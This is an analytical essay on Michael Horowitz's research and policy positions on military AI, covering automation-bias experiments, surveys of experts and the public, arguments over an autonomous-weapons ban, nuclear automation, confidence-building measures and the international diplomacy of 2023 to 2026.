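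They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it. People who know a little think they understand it but do not know where it fails, so they rely on it too much. With more knowledge, they learn when to use an algorithm and when to check it.

Trust also depended on more than knowledge. People switched answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. Information about testing made a substantial difference only to respondents who already had above-average trust in AI. Self-confidence also mattered. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

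Switching answers does not by itself show over-reliance, because it includes people who corrected a mistake as well as people the AI misled. Respondents also had no accuracy figure for their adviser, so there was no correct amount of trust to compare theirs with. Many had good reason to take advice, because the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing between two options. The best-informed respondents may have switched less because they had better judgment, or only because they were more confident in their first answer.

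Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that more AI background goes with better judgment. Among people with low practice scores who switched their answers after AI advice, they compared switches that corrected an error with switches that created one. Switches were correct about 50 percent of the time among those with little AI background and nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This supports their theory more directly than the curve does, but only for people who were bad at the task.

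The evidence for the downward part of the curve is also weaker than it looks. The index runs from 0 to 1, and about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31. The published coefficients give a switching rate of 16 percent only at a score of about 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background at all. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, so the hump is probably real, but it is about five percentage points high. The experiment provides little evidence about real experts because so few took part.

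### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

This time the researchers counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and failing to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

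| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials in the analysis | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice trials (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all trials in the analysis | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

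The first two rows measure the same mistake against different totals. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. But the AI was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could make the mistake in them. The regression counts only trials with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both rates. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. On either measure, cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the public.

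Some evidence suggests that the cadets were discerning rather than just stubborn. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's uses, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people.

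The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which gives about 524 trials before any such selection. The analysis includes 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The true rate of aversion could be far below 44 percent. The automation bias result is more reliable because a person had to change an answer to count as following wrong advice.

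The reason for the cadets' advantage is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against an explanation based on AI knowledge. However, they tested for a straight-line relationship, and the theory predicts a curve. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and people who can see the right answer need advice less. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

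The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little, but they accept that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher background scores. Young people surveyed in 2025 might have been more sceptical of AI advice than those in 2022, even without military training.

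Cadets also differ from serving officers in that they have not commanded troops in combat, and these cadets answered a 12-minute survey with nobody's life at risk. The experiment tested only one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice. It could not test whether people miss a threat because the system gave no alert, a mistake that a crew relying on an air-defence system for warnings could easily make.

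### How experts react to AI in a crisis

National security experts may respond to AI differently from people identifying aircraft. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which US national security experts considered crises between states. The experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. They also considered retaliation more justified when a rival accidentally killed American troops with an AI-enabled weapon than when the accident involved only human operators.

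AI could therefore make leaders more cautious at one point in a crisis and more aggressive at another. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that experts forgive mistakes by AI less readily than similar mistakes by people. That resembles algorithm aversion, but reluctance to go to war on the basis of an unfamiliar system's analysis may be reasonable. The reaction to accidents is more worrying, because a government that expects its rival to excuse a malfunction may be wrong.

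### Surveys of the public and AI researchers

Horowitz's surveys of attitudes to AI mostly date from before chatbots became common, so they are best read as a record of their time. His best-known survey is about "killer robots". The political scientist Charli Carpenter described her own 2013 survey on the subject in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). It found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons. Public opinion matters legally because campaigners argue that weapons offensive to the public conscience are already unlawful.

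Horowitz suspected that the answers depended on the question. In a 2016 article, he reported two survey experiments with members of the US public. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and support for using them rose when they would protect American troops. Carpenter criticised the article, and Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her "path-breaking" survey had been his point of departure. Carpenter's and Horowitz's results are compatible, because people can dislike a weapon in general and still accept it if a questioner gives them a good enough military reason, as a government also would.

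AI researchers distinguished more sharply between kinds of military work. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues, including Horowitz and Kahn, surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics. Anthropic later made a similar distinction in its Pentagon contract.

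Three other surveys by Horowitz and colleagues dealt mainly with civilian technology. In a survey of US adults, people familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. Among 690 US local officials, those who said they were familiar with AI were more likely to approve of several uses, including military surveillance. A comparison of American attitudes in 2018 and 2020 found little sign that COVID-19 had made people much keener on autonomous technology.

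In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) polled 111 security practitioners and experts about military AI between April and July 2026. About 87 percent had worked for the US government. Respondents ranked decisions moving too fast for human command as the top risk of military AI, followed by fully autonomous lethal systems. Fifty-six percent wanted a red line against lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

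In written answers, some survey respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise, and others warned about over-reliance and automation bias. One thought the security community overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, so the sample may over-represent people who already worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the survey. The survey is useful evidence of what some well-placed people think, but it does not measure how often people over-trust machines.

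### The danger from senior leaders

Horowitz told Schneider that senior leaders who know little about AI and trust it too much are a greater danger than autonomous weapons. He reasoned that a weapon has to pass tests, and that a trained operator uses it under set procedures and is accountable for the result. The same training, procedures and incentives do not necessarily apply to a president or defence secretary. Yet tools such as Maven, which are decision support systems rather than weapons, may give commanders increasingly specific recommendations.

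On the Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz said that some leaders may dismiss good advice from an algorithm because they owe their careers to their own expertise, while others may become infatuated with impressive technology. Which error occurs will depend on the person and the situation. He expects the next decade or so to be difficult, because junior officers will have grown up with AI while many of their superiors will not. The service academies have added AI to their teaching, and he wants training for senior decision-makers too. The think tank IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also recommends training commanders as well as operators, and the Political Declaration calls for states to train personnel to reduce automation bias.

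The consequences could be worst in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz argues that governments confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack have little reason to rush because of AI. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a very fast war might delegate launch authority or prepare to launch on warning of an attack. For that reason, he worries more about North Korea than about the United States. He also thinks autocrats may be tempted to use AI so that they can rely on fewer people. But leaders of all kinds like to keep control, which gives them a reason not to hand a launch decision to a machine.

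His experiments provide only indirect support for ranking senior leaders as the greater danger. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying ordinary adults partly by arguing that relatively low-level personnel, rather than elites in the White House, identify aircraft. By the same reasoning, the results are a poor guide to decisions made in the White House. A leader choosing between military options has advisers and often more than ten seconds, but no picture that reveals the right answer. The crisis experiment used more relevant people, and they were more cautious when AI had analysed the intelligence, the opposite of what Horowitz fears.

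That caution might not last. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. None of these experiments reproduced the situation of a commander whose software has been right for months.

Horowitz's ranking therefore depends mostly on his argument that institutions control weapons better than they control leaders' use of advice. This is plausible, but the two dangers are connected. Senior officials also approve autonomous weapons and can waive the reviews, so an official who trusts AI too much could misjudge both its advice and the weapons. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying mid- and late-career officers and running laboratory experiments with teams. The most useful study would give experienced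 commanders and their staff a system that is nearly always right and measure how often they notice when it is wrong.

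## Shared norms instead of a ban

Training and weapon reviews can make one country's forces more careful, but two careful militaries can still misread each other in a crisis. Governments disagree about which international rules would help. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries want legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Horowitz favours voluntary norms and practical safety measures that leave states free to use the technology.

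### The case against a ban

Across several works, Horowitz gives reasons for doubting a preemptive ban, meaning one adopted before a weapon is in wide use. He argues that nobody has settled what a ban would cover, that outsiders could not easily check compliance, and that militaries expect large benefits from autonomy.

The dispute over definitions matters because a ban must specify which weapons it covers. In their October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn trace the idea of self-guiding weapons back to 1916, when John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the technology would steer torpedoes to their targets. A broad ban would therefore cover a lot of old equipment. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by CNAS, Horowitz and CNAS researcher Paul Scharre caution that governments a century ago correctly foresaw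 dangers from poison gas and aerial bombing but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons as they matured.

Many supporters of a treaty reply that it need not cover all autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has proposed banning those that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricting the rest. Such a treaty would still allow ship defences that shoot at missiles, and would focus on the uses that Horowitz finds hardest to justify. This is a good answer to his objection, although negotiators would still have to agree on what "unpredictable" means.

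Verification is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but Horowitz and Scharre point out that nobody can see a weapon's programming from the outside. A government could show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot, then install software that lets it operate without one. A state that obeyed the ban might not learn until wartime that its enemy had broken it.

States have found some bans worth having even though they could not verify them. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons, with no provision for inspections, under the same UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. A treaty could also require militaries to keep sealed records of who authorised each attack, which investigators could open after a disputed strike. Horowitz's preferred measures are no easier to verify, and he and Scharre concede that common testing standards would be neither enforceable nor verifiable.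 But cheating does more harm under a ban, because a state that gives up a useful weapon may lose a battle, whereas it loses little by testing its weapons properly when a rival does not.

The military value of autonomy is therefore the most important part of Horowitz's case. Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to do the same job. But the old rules for attacking merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and the rules collapsed in the First World War. If autonomous weapons prove as useful as submarines, a ban might last only until the first major war.

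Critics answer that all governments need limits because each finds the weapons useful. Some AI researchers argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes war politically easier, because a leader who expects few casualties faces less opposition at home and may start small conflicts that later grow. Horowitz and Scharre accept part of this argument, writing that leaders might take more risks if they believe fewer lives are at stake. The effect is probably strongest when a powerful state attacks a weak one, because the war in Ukraine shows that drones do not spare soldiers in a long war between large armies. Better testing and training would not help with this problem, and a more reliable weapon could even make an attack more tempting.

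A ban may also come too late to be preemptive. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that autonomous machines killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Reports of such attacks are still few, so a treaty could come before the weapons spread widely, but not before their first use.

### Speed and the pressure to strike first

Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons carry risks. In a talk based on his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", he examined how their greater speed and reduced human control affect deterrence, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner, but NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that it can also make a country lose sooner.

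Before a war, a government that fears a quick defeat might field software it has not finished testing if it believes its rivals are doing the same. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose within hours might attack first, even if it would rather avoid war. Horowitz and Scharre call the rush to field weapons a "race to the bottom" on safety, and suggest that similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. They also concede that militaries arguably treat safety as secondary when they fear falling behind. This weakens Horowitz's frequent argument that militaries will be careful because they want weapons that work.

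He has been less consistent about whether an arms race is under way. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), he predicted many AI arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China, because AI is general-purpose software. Three years later, he and Scharre called concerns about an "AI arms race" overblown, partly because military spending on AI was fairly modest. The spending argument is much weaker now that the Trump administration has requested around $55 billion for autonomous warfare. The safety argument never depended on spending, since a government may cut corners on safety merely because it suspects that others are doing so.

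Autonomous weapons could also make a war harder to stop. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to turn back, so it might attack after leaders have agreed a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of a peace treaty had not yet reached them. If a drone fires without orders, the other side cannot quickly tell whether the attack was deliberate or an accident.

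Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, conclude that autonomous weapons are prone to spread and likely to increase crisis instability and the risk of escalation. Horowitz accepts that most of these dangers are possible, but he disagrees with such critics about how likely the dangers are and whether governments can manage them without giving up the weapons.

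### Nuclear forces

The same fear of losing quickly is most dangerous among countries with nuclear weapons. Horowitz has argued since *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), written with Scharre and Velez-Green, that insecure nuclear states are the most tempted by risky automation.

Their main historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. Officers were supposed to activate it in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an explosion, the system checked for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period, which accounts put at about 15 minutes to an hour, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Accounts differ on the details and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

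Perimeter had some logic, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning. But a sensor error combined with a communications failure could have brought the world close to an accidental nuclear war. In his 2026 article on strategic stability, Horowitz adds that an AI early-warning system would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because no large set of real ones exists.

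AI could also make nuclear forces seem less secure by helping rivals find them. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and sensor networks might follow submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. A launcher can move before a weapon reaches it, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors and much better batteries. But a government might still act on an exaggerated fear of AI surveillance. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when enthusiasm for AI is high enough that militaries deploy it but researchers have not yet solved its safety problems.

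The only firm limit Horowitz supports is human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the US government has accepted such a limit. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

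These promises are valuable, but they come from the countries that least need to make them. Russia has announced work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be tempted by automation. He acknowledges that insecure nuclear states may refuse such an agreement. Human control also does not remove the danger of automation bias.

### Confidence-building measures

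Rivals can reduce such dangers without trusting each other, as they did in the Cold War. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their navies. Such confidence-building measures depend on both sides wanting to avoid an unintended war. In their 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested versions for military AI as ideas for further study and gave the drawbacks of each.

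| Danger | Possible measures | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| General mistrust | Statements of principle, a code of conduct, talks between militaries, unofficial meetings of experts | States may not keep their promises, and talks on a broad code may collapse over details |
| Unreliable systems | Public commitments to testing, openness about test procedures, common standards, joint civilian research on safety | Rivals may end up with more effective weapons |
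| Accidental clashes | An agreement on incidents, markings that show a system is autonomous, areas closed to autonomous systems | States may cheat or misread signals, and may resist limits in territory they claim |
| Nuclear accidents | Human control of all launch decisions, no uncrewed aircraft or submarines with nuclear weapons | The least secure states have the most reason to refuse |

The proposed autonomous incidents agreement is the most concrete of these ideas. Its model, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out how ships should signal, and created regular meetings to discuss problems.

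Suppose an uncrewed American boat patrolling near a reef claimed by China loses contact with its operators and turns sharply towards a Chinese drone. Without an agreement, Chinese commanders have to guess whether someone in Washington has ordered an attack. Under an agreement, the US Navy would have told China in advance that autonomous boats would be in the area, and the boat might carry an agreed light or radio signal. Both countries would have programmed their machines to keep their distance and fire only if fired upon. Chinese officers could see that the boat had broken the rules and use a hotline to ask why. American officers could explain the fault, and the two navies could review the incident later.

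The agreement avoids the worst of the verification problem because it governs what machines visibly do. China could see that the boat had come too close without inspecting its code. Horowitz and Scharre also want rules that states would follow out of self-interest, as drivers keep to the agreed side of the road. For example, no machine would start a fight if each held its fire until another shot first.

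A machine following this "shoot-second" rule would have to determine whether jamming, a collision or a warning shot counts as an attack, and two machines could each classify the other's action as the first attack. Waiting is also a bad strategy if the first shot can destroy a whole force.

The record of similar agreements is mixed. Incidents between American and Chinese forces have continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. Agreements between India and China did not prevent their border clashes in 2020, but probably reduced the death toll, because soldiers on both sides mostly avoided using firearms. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that the 1972 agreement had reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly", and he expects an autonomous version to work best in peacetime. Such an agreement would still be worth having, since it would require little of states. A state could sign both an incidents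 agreement and a treaty, because the agreement covers accidental escalation and the treaty covers whom machines may kill.

### The Political Declaration

Horowitz soon had a chance to turn some of these ideas into policy. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The State Department led the effort, and Horowitz worked on it from the Pentagon. The first version mostly restated existing US policy. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that no other country publicly endorsed it at first.

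A revised version in November 2023 did much better, attracting more than 50 countries. It has ten measures, under which states should:

- adopt principles for responsible military AI;
- use legal reviews and other steps to comply with international law;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
- minimise unintended bias;
- make sure that personnel take appropriate care;
- use methods and records that their own defence staff can audit;
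- train users to understand the systems and avoid automation bias;
- give each system a well-defined purpose;
- test systems throughout their working lives;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

The list closely resembles the Pentagon's own rules, so the United States had to change little to follow it. It is not binding, prohibits no weapons and includes no inspections. The revision also dropped the first version's commitment to human control of nuclear decisions. CNAS urged the US government to rebuild agreement on that point and to persuade more of its military allies to sign on. By 2026, Horowitz counted 60 endorsers, not including China or Russia.

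The declaration could still be a useful starting point for a country with no policy on military AI. Its supporters met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to help each other carry it out. That process stopped in 2025, the first year of the second Trump administration. The text remains, but the practical help, arguably the most valuable part for smaller militaries, depended heavily on the US government's interest.

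### REAIM and the middle powers

A separate series of summits, REAIM, has also produced voluntary documents. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. About 60 countries endorsed each summit's document. The United States endorsed both, while China endorsed only the first.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed its "Pathways to Action", and neither the United States nor China did. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the decline to wider political divisions, especially between the United States and Europe. Governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign statements it might oppose.

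Horowitz and Kahn advise middle powers to continue anyway, rather than wait for American policy to settle. These countries created REAIM and could use it to share good practice, train less experienced militaries and take over some of the work once done under the Political Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn say they should keep inviting the United States and China but not worry about how much either participates.

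This advice could help spread competence, because dozens of militaries are buying AI systems and many have little policy to guide them. It does much less for crisis stability, since an agreement between Spain and South Korea cannot stop an American drone and a Chinese drone from starting a fight. Horowitz and Kahn complain that UN talks move at a "glacial pace", but support for voluntary cooperation has fallen since 2024, which weakens the claim that voluntary norms are the more realistic option.

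### The UN decision of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an expert group adopted the report of its 2024 to 2026 sessions on 4 September. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

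They got a weaker result. On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to develop rules by 2028. The rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The News International reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

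Supporters of a treaty now have a deadline and a commitment to work on actual rules. But any country can still block the result, so a binding text needs the consent of even the governments that least want one. If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. That would let willing states move ahead, but the largest military powers would probably stay out, as they did with those treaties.

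For Horowitz, a voluntary text would be close to the shared norms he wants, and it could attract countries that never endorsed the Political Declaration. The talks will also test his view that unclear definitions explain the long deadlock. Instead of a general ban, negotiators could set rules the Pentagon already follows, such as realistic testing, legal review and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. If the United States refused to make even those rules binding, unclear definitions would no longer be a convincing explanation.
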